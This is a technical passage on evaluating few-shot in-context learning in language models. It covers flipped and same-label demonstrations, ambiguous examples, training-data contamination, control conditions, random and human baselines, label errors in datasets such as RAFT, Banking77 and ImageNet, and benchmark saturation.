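In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the example labels on six two-class tasks, with 16 examples per class. Small models barely changed their answers. But the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing.

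A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how far a model follows the examples. If its accuracy with correct labels is *a*, and it adopts the flipped rule on a share *w* of the items, its accuracy with flipped labels is

*a* − *w*(2*a* − 1)

For text-davinci-002, this gives 0.903 − 0.806*w* = 0.225, so *w* is about 84%. A score near 50% is harder to interpret, because it could mean that a model follows the examples on half of the items or that the conflict makes it guess.

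Meaningless label names also hurt small models much more than large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored around chance with 8 and 62 billion weights but well above chance with 540 billion. This is the best evidence that size matters, because the PaLM models were trained on the same data and differ only in size, while OpenAI had not published the sizes of its instruction-tuned models.

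Instruction tuning made PaLM better at classifying with meaningless label names, by 9.6 points for the smallest version, but less likely to follow flipped labels. When all labels were flipped, the original PaLM models' accuracy on the true labels fell as low as 31%, while the tuned versions' accuracy never dropped below chance. The tuning data used ordinary label names, which probably strengthened the models' association of those names with their usual meanings.

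A model can score well without learning a new concept, even when the labels are "foo" and "bar". If the task is film-review sentiment, the model may already be able to tell positive reviews from negative ones and only need to learn that "bar" means positive, which can take as little as one example.

### Inverted labels in newer small models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test with eight open models of 1 to 12 billion weights and up to eight examples. The labels were swapped in two-class tasks and permuted in the others. Here are some of the accuracies for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

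| Dataset | No examples | Eight correct labels | Eight inverted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| MNLI (logical relation between sentences) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

The inverted examples made the model's answers less consistent with the true labels more than they taught it the new ones. On SST-2, the model gave the true label for 47.4% of the reviews and the inverted one for 52.6%, so it followed neither meaning reliably. On AG News, 43.9% of the answers matched the true topic, 20.8% matched the permuted label and 35.3% matched neither.

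The paper's headline result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in all models. This result is meaningless because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted label, which always differ. Even a model that followed the inverted examples perfectly would score zero. The accuracies are sound evidence that eight examples don't reliably overturn the usual meaning of a label in models of this size, but more examples might. Sentiment accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points with one inverted example and by more than 40 points with eight, and Wei and colleagues used 32.

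On QQP, examples whose labels were all wrong raised accuracy by 31 points over the prompt without examples. The model can't have learned the right rule from them, so most of the gain from correct examples on this dataset probably comes from something else, such as reduced label bias.

### Examples that all share one label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested what happens when every example has the same label. In the main task, the model reads a short description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and must answer "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples were labelled "cat", six base models with up to 8 billion weights each answered "dog" for at most 12% of the dog descriptions. When the examples included both labels, they did so for between 51% and 86%.

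These percentages refer only to the class whose label is missing from the examples. A model that always answered "cat" would get 0% on the dogs and 100% on the cats, or 50% overall on a balanced test, so 12% here is equivalent to about 56% in overall accuracy, the usual measure. The failure is still severe. Qwen3-8B recognised 42% of the dogs when seven of the eight examples had the label "cat", and none when all eight did. In another test, a single example with the other label raised accuracy from 0% to 100% if it came last, but made no difference if it came first.

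The models probably contained the knowledge needed for the task. Liu used the logit lens, which turns the internal state of each layer of a network into a prediction. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers favoured the right animal almost every time, even when every example was labelled "cat", but the later layers reversed this. When the prompt included both labels, the middle layers were also nearly perfect, but final accuracy was only 49%, so giving every example the same label can't be the only cause of the errors.

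Leaving out one class can cause the same problem. In a version with dogs, cats, birds and fish, three models classified 78% to 92% of the items correctly when the examples covered all four animals. When no example had the label "dog", accuracy on dogs was between 1% and 46%. Many classes in RAFT's banking task also have no example. However, Liu's prompts contained only descriptions and labels, and an instruction that lists every label may reduce the effect.

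Two instruction-tuned models also showed gaps of 52 to 87 points between mixed and identical labels when they received the bare text. Putting the text into the normal chat format reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B and reversed it for Qwen2.5-7B. These results are too few to support a general rule.

### Why these results are compatible

The experiments changed the labels in different ways, so it makes sense that a model could be unaffected by random labels but still react to flipped or identical ones. With two classes, random labels are right about half the time, so they don't support any particular wrong rule, and the model can rely on what it learned in training. Flipped labels all support the same wrong rule, and identical labels support giving the same answer every time.

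Random labels also reduce accuracy more when there are more classes, because fewer of them are correct by chance. In Liu's test with four animals, random labels reduced accuracy from 78–92% to 45–73%. The small losses that Min and colleagues found are therefore a poor guide to a task like Banking77, where only one random label in 77 would be correct.

Model size explains much of the remaining difference. Min and colleagues' largest model was GPT-3, which Wei and colleagues group with the small models because its accuracy never fell below chance when labels were flipped. The two studies agree about that model, and flipping labels had the strongest effect on later models. Greater responsiveness to examples isn't always an advantage. Of the six models in Liu's main test, the largest lost the most accuracy when all the labels were the same.

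How much examples help also depends on how well the model can already do the task. Correctly labelled examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 2 points on SST-2, from 90.4%, and by almost 17 points on MNLI, from 60.9%. A test that uses only film reviews, like those in SST-2, will therefore understate how much examples help on tasks that are harder for the model.

### Examples that fit several rules

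Correct examples can fit more than one rule. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with the pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris, which fit both "capital" and "largest city". The two rules give different answers for the United States. The pairs Australia–Sydney and Turkey–Istanbul rule out "capital".

In one experiment, they gave two Qwen3 models the name of a country and asked for the sport associated with it. Ambiguous examples paired countries with sports that several rules could explain, while identifying examples used distinctive national sports. The test questions were the same for both. These are the accuracies, averaged over five runs:

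| Examples | 235B model, ambiguous | 235B model, identifying | 30B model, ambiguous | 30B model, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.421 | 0.122 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.151 | 0.410 |
| 8 | 0.202 | 0.602 | 0.164 | 0.559 |

Adding more examples helped a lot if they were identifying, but not if they were ambiguous. A second task, naming a person associated with a company, gave the same ranking. With eight examples, the larger model scored 0.648 if they were ambiguous and 0.845 if they were identifying.

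Tong and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of Bayesian inference, in which the error after *N* examples shrinks roughly as

β*e*^(−α*N*)

Here α is the average evidence that one example provides against the closest competing rule, and β covers everything that doesn't depend on *N*. The check uses arithmetic modulo 17, where the rule is addition, subtraction or multiplication and 5% of the answers are wrong. The example "0, 0 → 0" fits all three rules, so its α is zero and repeating it doesn't help identify the rule. If the three rules give different answers, a correct example multiplies the odds of the true rule against either of the others by 0.95/(0.05/16), or 304. After one such example, an ideal reasoner gives the wrong rules a combined probability of 4% on average. When only a quarter of the examples distinguish the rules, that probability is still 50% after one example and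 7.5% after eight.

The language-model experiment is weaker evidence than the arithmetic because it used short answers instead of choices from a fixed label set, and each pool had only ten examples. The identifying examples may also have resembled the test answers more closely, which would help the model for a different reason.

The same principle applies to classification. In RAFT's hate-speech task, the annotators used a narrower definition of hate speech than the ordinary one. A tweet that abuses immigrants fits both definitions, but a tweet that abuses another group and is labelled "not hate speech" fits only the narrower one. A random sample may contain few tweets of the second kind, so whoever writes the prompt should look for them among the labelled items or state the distinction in the instruction.

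### When the task was in the training data

A model may already know a task because it was trained on the dataset used to build the benchmark. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish between training data that contains test items with their labels and training data that contains any labelled examples of the task. The second kind is enough to make the label "zero-shot" or "few-shot" inaccurate, even if the model has never seen a test item.

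One study compared 12 models on 16 classification datasets, giving 192 model-dataset pairs. In 136 pairs, the dataset was released before the cutoff for the model's training data, and in the other 56 it was released afterwards. The models beat the baseline of always giving the same answer significantly more often on datasets released before their cutoff. The later datasets were apparently no harder, since the accuracy of fine-tuned models on a dataset was unrelated to its year of release.

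Li and Flanigan also asked the models to produce training examples for each task. GPT-3.5 could do this for all nine datasets from before 2021. After they removed the later datasets for which a model could produce examples, 51 model-dataset pairs remained, and the model significantly beat the constant-answer baseline in only one of them.

This doesn't rule out real few-shot ability. More than half of the 51 pairs involve the four models with the oldest training data, and those models were weak by later standards. Comparing each model's results on older and newer datasets partly corrects for this, and the models still did better on the older ones. But better models could do well on new tasks that those four were too weak to handle.

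These checks are imperfect. A search of the tuning data for Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, found film-review sentiment examples that the model didn't produce when asked. Asking Vicuna, another model, for examples revealed a news dataset that the search had missed. A positive result from either method is strong evidence of contamination, but a negative result is only weak evidence against it. Comparing release dates catches more cases, but other differences between old and new datasets can look like contamination.

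Instruction tuning can expose a model to many benchmark tasks before it is tested on them. The chat versions of Llama-2 were first tuned on Flan, a collection of tasks with instructions, and Reif and Schwartz report that about 20% of Flan comes from Super-NaturalInstructions. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly which items were included. When a chat model beats its base version on Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, the gain may reflect training on the same tasks as well as a better ability to follow instructions.

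A model may have seen examples from a dataset even if the dataset was released after the model's training cut-off. GPT-3 models could produce examples from FOMC, a monetary policy dataset that came out after their official cut-off. Its creators had tested GPT-3 on it before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used those inputs to update the models.

### Whether examples still help

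Examples often add little on tasks where current models already perform well. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found only small and statistically unreliable gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, whose F1 was already above 0.84 without examples. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B did best without examples. Llama 3.3 70B's score dropped sharply with one or two examples and only partly recovered with five or eight.

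Examples remain valuable when the labels follow a specialised convention. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) had models mark which words count as informative in the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.817 |
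| Mistral-7B | 0.549 | 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.385 | 0.782 |

One fixed set of examples worked as well as examples selected separately for each passage. The models were small, and a larger one might already know the clinical scoring rules.

Reasoning also affects the comparison, because it can improve a model's answers even when the model sees no examples. *TextReasoningBench* tested classification without examples and found that long reasoning raised macro-F1 on sarcasm from 56.41 to 68.93 for Kimi-K2 and from 53.68 to 63.95 for DeepSeek-V3.2. On news topics, however, GPT-5 did best when it answered directly. A benchmark maker who adds examples and reasoning at the same time won't know which changed the score.

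Correctly labelled examples can also lower a model's accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave instruction-tuned models 32 film-review examples, some of which they had reworded to reverse the sentiment. In a sentence calling a film wonderful, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" and the label from "positive" to "negative". All the labels were still correct, and the instruction named the task and the two permitted answers. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell across model families, sometimes below the score without examples. Qiu and colleagues suggest that many negated examples lead a model to classify the target text as if it also contained a reversal. Examples should therefore resemble the test texts, and a set of unusual cases chosen to clarify a boundary should include some ordinary ones.

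If the examples are very similar to the target item, a language model may hardly be necessary. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) compared three language models with two simple classifiers given the same ten examples. One classifier copies the labels of the nearest examples, and the other is logistic regression, a standard statistical method. When the examples were highly relevant, the language models behaved much like these classifiers. The labels on the examples then clearly affect the answers, but a good score may depend more on the selection of examples than on the model.

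### Controls for a benchmark

The most useful addition to a few-shot score is the zero-shot score on the same items. If the two are about equal, the examples had no measurable effect, and the result should not count as evidence of learning from the prompt. The zero-shot prompt should state the answer format clearly. Otherwise, the comparison will partly measure how much the examples helped by showing that format.

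A control with relabelled examples shows how much of the gain from examples depends on correct labels. The simplest version shuffles the labels among the examples, which keeps the number of each label the same and so leaves majority-label bias roughly unchanged. Suppose a model scores 60% without examples, 72% with shuffled labels and 80% with correct ones. Then 12 points of the 20-point gain come from things such as the format and the kind of text, and 8 depend on the pairing of texts and labels. Flipped labels are less suitable because they teach the wrong rule, which exaggerates the importance of correct labels. As with any few-shot score, the benchmark maker should average over several shuffles.

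Replacing the label names with meaningless ones tests whether a model can use the examples at all. The instruction must then leave out the original names and definitions, since they would give away the answer. Without examples, the expected score is chance, so any score reliably above chance must come from the examples. This test doesn't suit tasks with more classes than examples, because some of the names would never appear in the prompt.

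The best protection against contamination is to collect and label texts after the model's training data ends, and to keep the labels private. When a newer model comes out, the same dataset has to be treated as old. The provider's rules on using customer data are also worth checking before sending unpublished items with their labels to a commercial model. Lower accuracy on the new texts than on an old public set may reflect memorisation of the old set or a difference in difficulty. Larson and Leach's new documents, for example, were easier for language models than the old ones in RVL-CDIP.

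A model can't have memorised the answers for new texts, but it may already know how to do the task, such as judging the sentiment of a film review from last week. To test whether a model can learn a rule from examples, the benchmark needs a rule that the model can't already know. In the semiconductor task, for instance, the makers could decide that the first institution named determines the label of a joint affiliation. They would leave this rule out of the instruction and include several joint affiliations among the examples. They should then report accuracy on joint affiliations separately, because the model can classify the other items without the rule.

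## Comparing a score with people, simple baselines and faulty labels

The controls just described show how much of a few-shot score comes from the examples, but judging whether the score is good requires other comparisons. A benchmark report should give a floor (what a program can score without reading the texts), the scores of people and competing methods, and a ceiling (the highest score that the gold labels allow). An accuracy of 85% is poor on RAFT's Terms of Service task, where giving the same answer every time scores about 89%, but it would be close to the ceiling on a dataset where one label in eight is wrong.

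### The floor

The usual baseline for accuracy is a program that always gives the same answer, but this baseline can be too low for macro-F1. On a balanced two-class task, such a program has a macro-F1 of 0.33, while a coin toss has 0.50. If a program guesses at random, choosing each label as often as it occurs, its precision, recall and F1 for a class are all about equal to the class's share of the items. These shares sum to 1, so their average, the macro-F1, is about 1 divided by the number of classes.

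RAFT has eight tasks with two classes, two with three and one with 77, so picking classes at random with equal probability would average about 0.43. The constant-answer baseline that Alex and colleagues published averages 0.331. GPT-3 without examples scored 0.292, lower than both.

The random-guessing baseline also rises when researchers try several prompts and report the best one. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best prompt's score should then be compared with the best score from the same number of random guessers. On 100 yes/no items, a single guesser gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5. The best of ten guessers gets almost 58 right on average.

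To calculate this exactly, let F(*k*) be the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* items right. All *t* guessers get at most *k* right with probability F(*k*)^*t*, so the expected accuracy of the best one on *n* items is

(1/*n*) × Σ *k* × (F(*k*)^*t* − F(*k* − 1)^*t*)

where the sum runs over all values of *k* from 0 to *n*. For yes/no items, this gives:

| Items | One guesser | Best of 10 | Best of 200 |
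|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 100 | 50% | 58% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 52% | 54% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 51% | 52% |

Selection matters most on small sets, such as RAFT's 50 labelled items. The same approach gives the chance of reaching a particular score by guessing. If the best of ten prompts gets 60 of 100 items right, a single guesser would do at least as well 2.8% of the time, but the best of ten guessers would do so 25% of the time.

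Yauney and Mimno applied this test to six language models of about 7 billion weights on 16 tasks, choosing the best of up to 200 sets of examples. The best score was above ordinary chance in 255 of 288 experiments. In 56 of those 255, or 22%, it was no higher than the best score expected from the random guessers. The models were small and compressed, and the tasks were deliberately hard, so this percentage would be lower for a strong model on an easy task.

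This floor is somewhat strict because it assumes independent guessers. One model's answers under ten prompts are usually similar, so the best of its ten scores is less likely to be high by luck. The stricter floor also applies only to the items used to choose the prompt. If the researcher then runs the chosen prompt once on new items, the ordinary floor is the right one.

### RAFT's results in 2021

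Alex and colleagues compared GPT-3 with crowdworkers and with AdaBoost, an older method that needs no language model. Their version combined 100 small decision trees, which used only counts of words and short phrases and learned from the same 50 labelled items. The table also includes PET, a method that other researchers entered later. All scores are macro-F1:

| Task | Crowdworkers | PET | GPT-3 | AdaBoost | Constant answer |
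|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse drug effects | 0.830 | 0.822 | 0.686 | 0.543 | 0.446 |
| Banking77 | 0.607 | 0.593 | 0.299 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| Impact statements | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.353 |
| OneStopEnglish | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.431 | 0.475 | 0.164 |
| Overruling | 0.917 | 0.908 | 0.937 | 0.838 | 0.337 |
| Semiconductor institutions | 0.908 | 0.816 | 0.769 | 0.455 | 0.271 |
| Systematic review | 0.468 | 0.493 | 0.516 | 0.506 | 0.493 |
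| TAI safety research | 0.609 | 0.638 | 0.656 | 0.556 | 0.344 |
| Terms of Service | 0.627 | 0.576 | 0.574 | 0.560 | 0.471 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.483 | 0.526 | 0.443 | 0.366 |
| Twitter complaints | 0.897 | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.625 | 0.391 |
| **Average** | **0.735** | **0.696** | **0.627** | **0.514** | **0.331** |

GPT-3's average is 0.113 above AdaBoost's, and nearly half of that lead comes from two tasks, Banking77 and the semiconductor institutions. Both favour knowledge that 50 examples can't supply. AdaBoost, which works from word counts, can't identify imec as a research institute, or interpret a label such as "change_pin" if it has had no example of it. On Terms of Service, GPT-3 scored only 0.014 higher than AdaBoost, and on the graded news articles of OneStopEnglish it scored lower. Without AdaBoost's score for comparison, a reader might take GPT-3's 0.574 on Terms of Service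 as evidence that it could interpret contracts.

The smaller language models did worse than AdaBoost on average. GPT-Neo scored 0.481 and GPT-2 0.458, only slightly above the 0.43 expected from guessing. Alex and colleagues gave these models as many examples as they gave GPT-3, although the smaller models had shorter context windows, so these scores probably understate what the models could do.

### A small model trained on the same labels

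The 50 labelled items can also serve to fine-tune a small model. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, did this with PET, the fill-in-the-blank method they had used on FewGLUE. For most RAFT tasks, PET worked as follows:

1. They turned the task into a question followed by a blank, using four combinations of question wording and answer words such as "yes" and "no".
2. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model on the 50 labelled items for each combination, which makes twelve models.
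3. The twelve models together labelled the test texts, and a final classifier learned from those labels.

PET averaged 0.696 on RAFT, almost 0.07 more than GPT-3, with a model several orders of magnitude smaller. Its largest gains over GPT-3 were 0.294 on Banking77 and 0.215 on OneStopEnglish. Schick and Schütze had chosen most of PET's settings using three other datasets, so the result didn't depend on extra labelled items from RAFT. In those earlier tests, PET with 23 question formats did better than a model trained on the best single format, which largely removes the need to choose a prompt.

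Schick and Schütze describe PET as close to human performance on seven of RAFT's eleven tasks. One of these is the systematic review task, where PET gave every paper the same answer, which they noticed before submitting. On hate speech, its score of 0.483 is slightly below what guessing would get. But PET still shows that a computer could do better with 50 labels than GPT-3 did in 2021.

More labels help the fine-tuned model further. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many it needs to catch up with a prompted one. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on growing samples from eight datasets and recorded when the average score passed that of the best prompted model:

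| Dataset | Classes | Labels needed to match a prompt without examples | Labels needed to match a prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS (requests to a digital assistant) | 7 | 30 | 50 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 40 | 50 |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 30 | 250 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 2 | 350 | 375 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 2 | 350 | 500 |
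| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |

The paper's headline figure is 100 labels on average, but in this table the median is about 195 for prompts without examples and 340 for prompts with them. The range is more useful than the average or the medians because fine-tuning caught up quickly on tasks with many topics and slowly on SST-2 and BoolQ.

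Scores also vary between runs, mainly because the examples in the prompt are chosen at random. Pecher and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter crossing point, where the fine-tuned model's average minus one standard deviation exceeds the prompted model's average plus one standard deviation. For prompts with examples, this raised the number of labels needed for fine-tuning from 300 to 800 on AG News. On SNIPS, even the full 15,000 labelled items weren't enough.

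The prompted models in this study included GPT-4o mini and Llama-3 with 8 billion weights, so current models would raise many of the crossing points. Pecher and colleagues also wrote the prompt for Mistral-7B and used it for every model, which probably lowered the other models' scores.

Small fine-tuned models remain competitive with newer ones on the standard datasets. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that they matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SST-2, AG News, DBPedia and the IMDB film reviews, at much lower cost and with faster replies. On less familiar material, the result depends on which large model is used. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), which tests the detection of anxiety in social media posts, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion weights narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Luna. The better of the two large models scored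 0.846, which was 4 points above the other and 1.5 points above the best BERT-type model, at 0.831.

The anxiety study also shows that a model fine-tuned on one dataset can depend heavily on a few words. When the researchers deleted certain keywords from the posts, the best BERT-type model's score fell from 0.831 to 0.702. Such a model may lose much of its accuracy on posts that express the same thing in other words.

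The price of labels also matters in a practical comparison. RAFT's crowdworkers supplied 6,000 labels, plus those from a qualification round, for $2,030 in total, so each label cost at most 34 cents. At that price, 300 more labels would cost about $100, compared with $2,600 for running GPT-3 on the test sets. Labels from a lawyer or doctor would cost far more.

### How the human score came about

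For every task except the systematic review, the "human" score in RAFT comes from the combined answers of screened workers on the crowdsourcing platform Surge, so it does not describe a typical person. In the screening round, workers labelled up to 20 of the 50 labelled items, with the other 30 as reference examples. Those who completed at least ten and reached at least the median accuracy qualified for the main round, where five of them labelled each of 100 random test items. The most common answer became the human label. Workers had the same instructions as the models and could search the web.

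A majority vote among workers is more accurate than the workers are individually. If each of five workers labels 75% of two-class items correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Real workers tend to get the same items wrong, so the gain is smaller. A model that matches the majority vote's accuracy is probably still more accurate than the average worker. Readers can't tell by how much if a benchmark reports only the vote, so it should also publish the individual labels.

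The comparison is also imprecise because the samples are small. At an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 6 points either way on 150 items, the size of RAFT's smallest test set, and about 8 points on the 100 items that the workers labelled. These margins are also a rough guide for macro-F1 on tasks that aren't too unbalanced. PET and the workers both scored 0.857 on the impact statements, but with samples this small, one could still be 9 points better than the other.

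Crowdworkers are a particularly weak standard for specialist work. Alex and colleagues marked four tasks as needing expertise:

| Task | Crowdworkers minus GPT-3 | Approximate margin of the workers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse drug effects | +0.144 | 0.07 |
| Terms of Service | +0.053 | 0.09 |
| Overruling | −0.020 | 0.05 |
| TAI safety research | −0.047 | 0.10 |

The workers were clearly better only on adverse drug effects. The other three differences are within the margin, so the data don't support the claim that GPT-3 was better than people at recognising overruled decisions or AI-safety research. Even a clear lead over these workers would be weak evidence of how GPT-3 compares with lawyers or safety researchers. Alex and colleagues pointed out that, in practice, somebody with legal training would label the Overruling data, and they invited others to collect stronger human baselines.

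An expert might also disagree with the gold labels on TAI safety research. Riedel and Deibel, who made the bibliography, describe their criteria as subjective and say they undoubtedly made mistakes in applying them. A low human score on such a task can mean that the workers lacked knowledge, or that they disagreed with the labellers about what belongs in the category.

### What disagreement between annotators implies

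Two annotators who disagree can't both match the gold label, so their rate of agreement helps estimate the ceiling, which is the score a perfect classifier would get. If each annotator independently mislabels 10% of two-class items, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the items. If the gold labels come from one of them, a perfect classifier will score only 90%. With a majority vote of three such annotators, the share of wrong gold labels falls to 2.8% and the ceiling rises to about 97%.

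This calculation assumes that each item has a correct answer and that annotators disagree only by mistake, but some disagreements are about what the class means. RAFT's gold labels for the impact statements come from a majority vote of three contractors, but the dataset's documentation calls what counts as a harmful application highly subjective. If two of three people see a harmful application and the third doesn't, collecting more votes would measure how common each view is without making either one correct. A model that sides with the minority on such items may be no worse than one that sides with the majority.

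Agreement can also be high when the labels are wrong, because misleading instructions may lead annotators to make the same mistake. The rate of agreement is therefore only a rough guide to the ceiling. A model that matches the gold labels more often than two annotators match each other isn't necessarily better than people. It may be predicting the majority view, which is easier to match than any one person's answers.

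Having annotators discuss the items they disagree on helps separate the two kinds of disagreement. In a review of labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, at least two experts judged each image. They agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest together.

### Faulty gold labels in well-known test sets

The ImageNet review was part of the best-known study of wrong test labels, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). The study covered ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. For each dataset, a classifier predicted labels for items it hadn't been trained on, and a program flagged items for which another label looked more likely than the recorded one. Five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged item, or each of a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The study counted a recorded label as an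 error if fewer than three of the five supported it.

The average error rate was at least 3.3%. Among the three text datasets, the rate was 1.1% in 20 Newsgroups, 2.9% in the IMDB film reviews and 3.9% in Amazon reviews. The crowdworkers rejected about half of the automatic flags on average across all ten datasets, so a flag alone is weak evidence that a label is wrong.

These rates are minimums because the workers saw only flagged items. When the experts checked a random sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16%, which would raise the total for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%. In more than half of these problem images, two labels were both right. The crowdworkers spent 5 seconds on each image, while the experts spent 67. On the flagged images, the workers more often accepted the program's suggested label where the experts thought neither label fitted.

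Correcting the label errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image models, but on the mislabelled images alone, scoring by the corrected labels nearly reversed it. NASNet, a large model, fell from 1st to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st. Part of the reversal is automatic, since a model that reproduces the wrong label can't also give the right one. But the reversal also shows that the larger models had learned the errors. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of correctable errors in the test set rose from 2.9% to 9%.

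### When wrong labels change a ranking

Random errors lower every score and narrow the gaps between models, but they don't favour any model. If a share *e* of two-class labels is wrong for reasons unrelated to a model's mistakes, a model with true accuracy *a* will have a measured accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 10% of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 86% and 82%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, but the better model still scores higher on average.

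Systematic errors are worse because a model can learn them. In RVL-CDIP, for example, 87% of the invoices that Larson and Leach relabelled became budgets. Suppose again that 10% of the labels are wrong, but that they follow such a pattern:

| | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on correctly labelled items | 95% | 93% |
| Reproduces the wrong label on the others | 5% | 75% |
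| Measured accuracy | 86% | 91% |
| True accuracy | up to 95% | up to 86% |

The fine-tuned model scores higher on the test although it is worse at the task. It was trained on labels that contain the same errors, while the prompted model saw only a few examples. In all the comparisons above, some of the fine-tuned models' advantage over prompted models may likewise come from learning a dataset's errors, and some from learning legitimate conventions that the prompt left out, as probably happened with the Reddit comments. Accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

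### Banking77 and Tobacco3482

RAFT's banking task comes from a dataset with suspicious labels. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, noticed that their classifier was confusing many of the 77 classes and searched the 10,003 training queries for mistakes. They used Northcutt and colleagues' flagging method and a second program that looked for pairs of very similar queries with different labels. Together, the two flagged 1,428 queries, or 14%. In one of the paper's examples, a question about how many days a new card takes to process is labelled "contactless_not_working".

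When Ying and Thomas removed the flagged queries, their classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2% to 92.4%. The study supports the conclusion that Banking77 has a good number of wrong or interchangeable labels, at least in its training set, and that a score of 100% on it is not a sensible target. It doesn't prove that 14% of the labels are wrong, because nobody had checked the flags by hand, and the two programs suggested the same new label for only 80 of the 127 queries that both flagged. Removing items that are difficult for a classifier also raises its score when the labels are right.

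Checking labels by hand gives firmer results. For *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) wrote labelling guidelines for a popular collection of scanned documents and inspected every document in it. They found that 11.7% of the documents had an improper label and 16.7% had several valid ones. These label problems caused 35% of a leading model's mistakes on the dataset. If that model's measured accuracy were 90%, counting those answers as correct would raise it to 93.5%.

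But that correction would be one-sided, because some answers counted as right will have matched a wrong label, and fixing those labels lowers the score. Anyone who rechecks only the items a model got "wrong" will therefore overestimate its accuracy. The same problem arises when benchmark makers recheck only the items on which several strong models disagree with the gold label. This finds errors efficiently, but estimating the error rate requires a random sample.

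Such a sample can be small. If a checker looks at 200 random test items and finds 14 wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 7%, and Wilson's interval runs from about 4% to 11%. A classifier that makes no mistakes would then score somewhere between 89% and 96%. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tests methods for stopping the check once the estimate is precise enough. On a corrected set of about 300,000 words from news articles, with labels for names of people, places and organisations, one of its methods typically stopped after 281 checks. A few hundred careful checks take little work compared with the rest of a benchmark, and the result would help readers interpret every later score.

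### Which tests still separate the best models

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling, or to each other, that we can learn little about them from the remaining differences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that tests meant to stay hard for years now reach this point in months. Few-shot classification tasks are older and easier than most of those tests.

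LegalBench is close to saturation for the leading models. Vals AI, a company that tests models, maintains a leaderboard for this benchmark by Guha and colleagues. These are some of the accuracies as of 13 October 2026:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.97% |
| GPT-5 | 86.02% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 82.21% |
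| GPT-3.5 | 64.37% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 51.87% |

The top 20 models are within 3 points of each other, and the best is only about 6 points ahead of GPT-4o. The leaderboard still distinguishes strong models from weak ones, but it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is better at legal classification than Gemini 4 Argon. Some low scores may reflect the format of the replies. Command R scores 32.97%, which is suspiciously low for a benchmark with so many yes/no tasks.

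It is unclear why the scores level off below 90%. Wrong gold labels, unsuitable prompts and hard questions could all contribute. On the covenant-not-to-sue task described earlier, the prompt was the main problem. According to *Confidently Wrong*, GPT-5.4 got 53.9% of 154 items right with the standard few-shot prompt and 92.9% with a prompt that gave only the rule, the clause and the question. The paper's own system got 97.4% on the same items, so a score at least that high is possible with these gold labels. Another system's score can therefore be useful even to someone who will never use that system.

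Film-review sentiment is saturated for practical purposes. GPT-5.2 had a macro-F1 of about 96 in the tests described earlier, which would be almost the highest possible score if 3% of the labels were wrong, as in the IMDB reviews.

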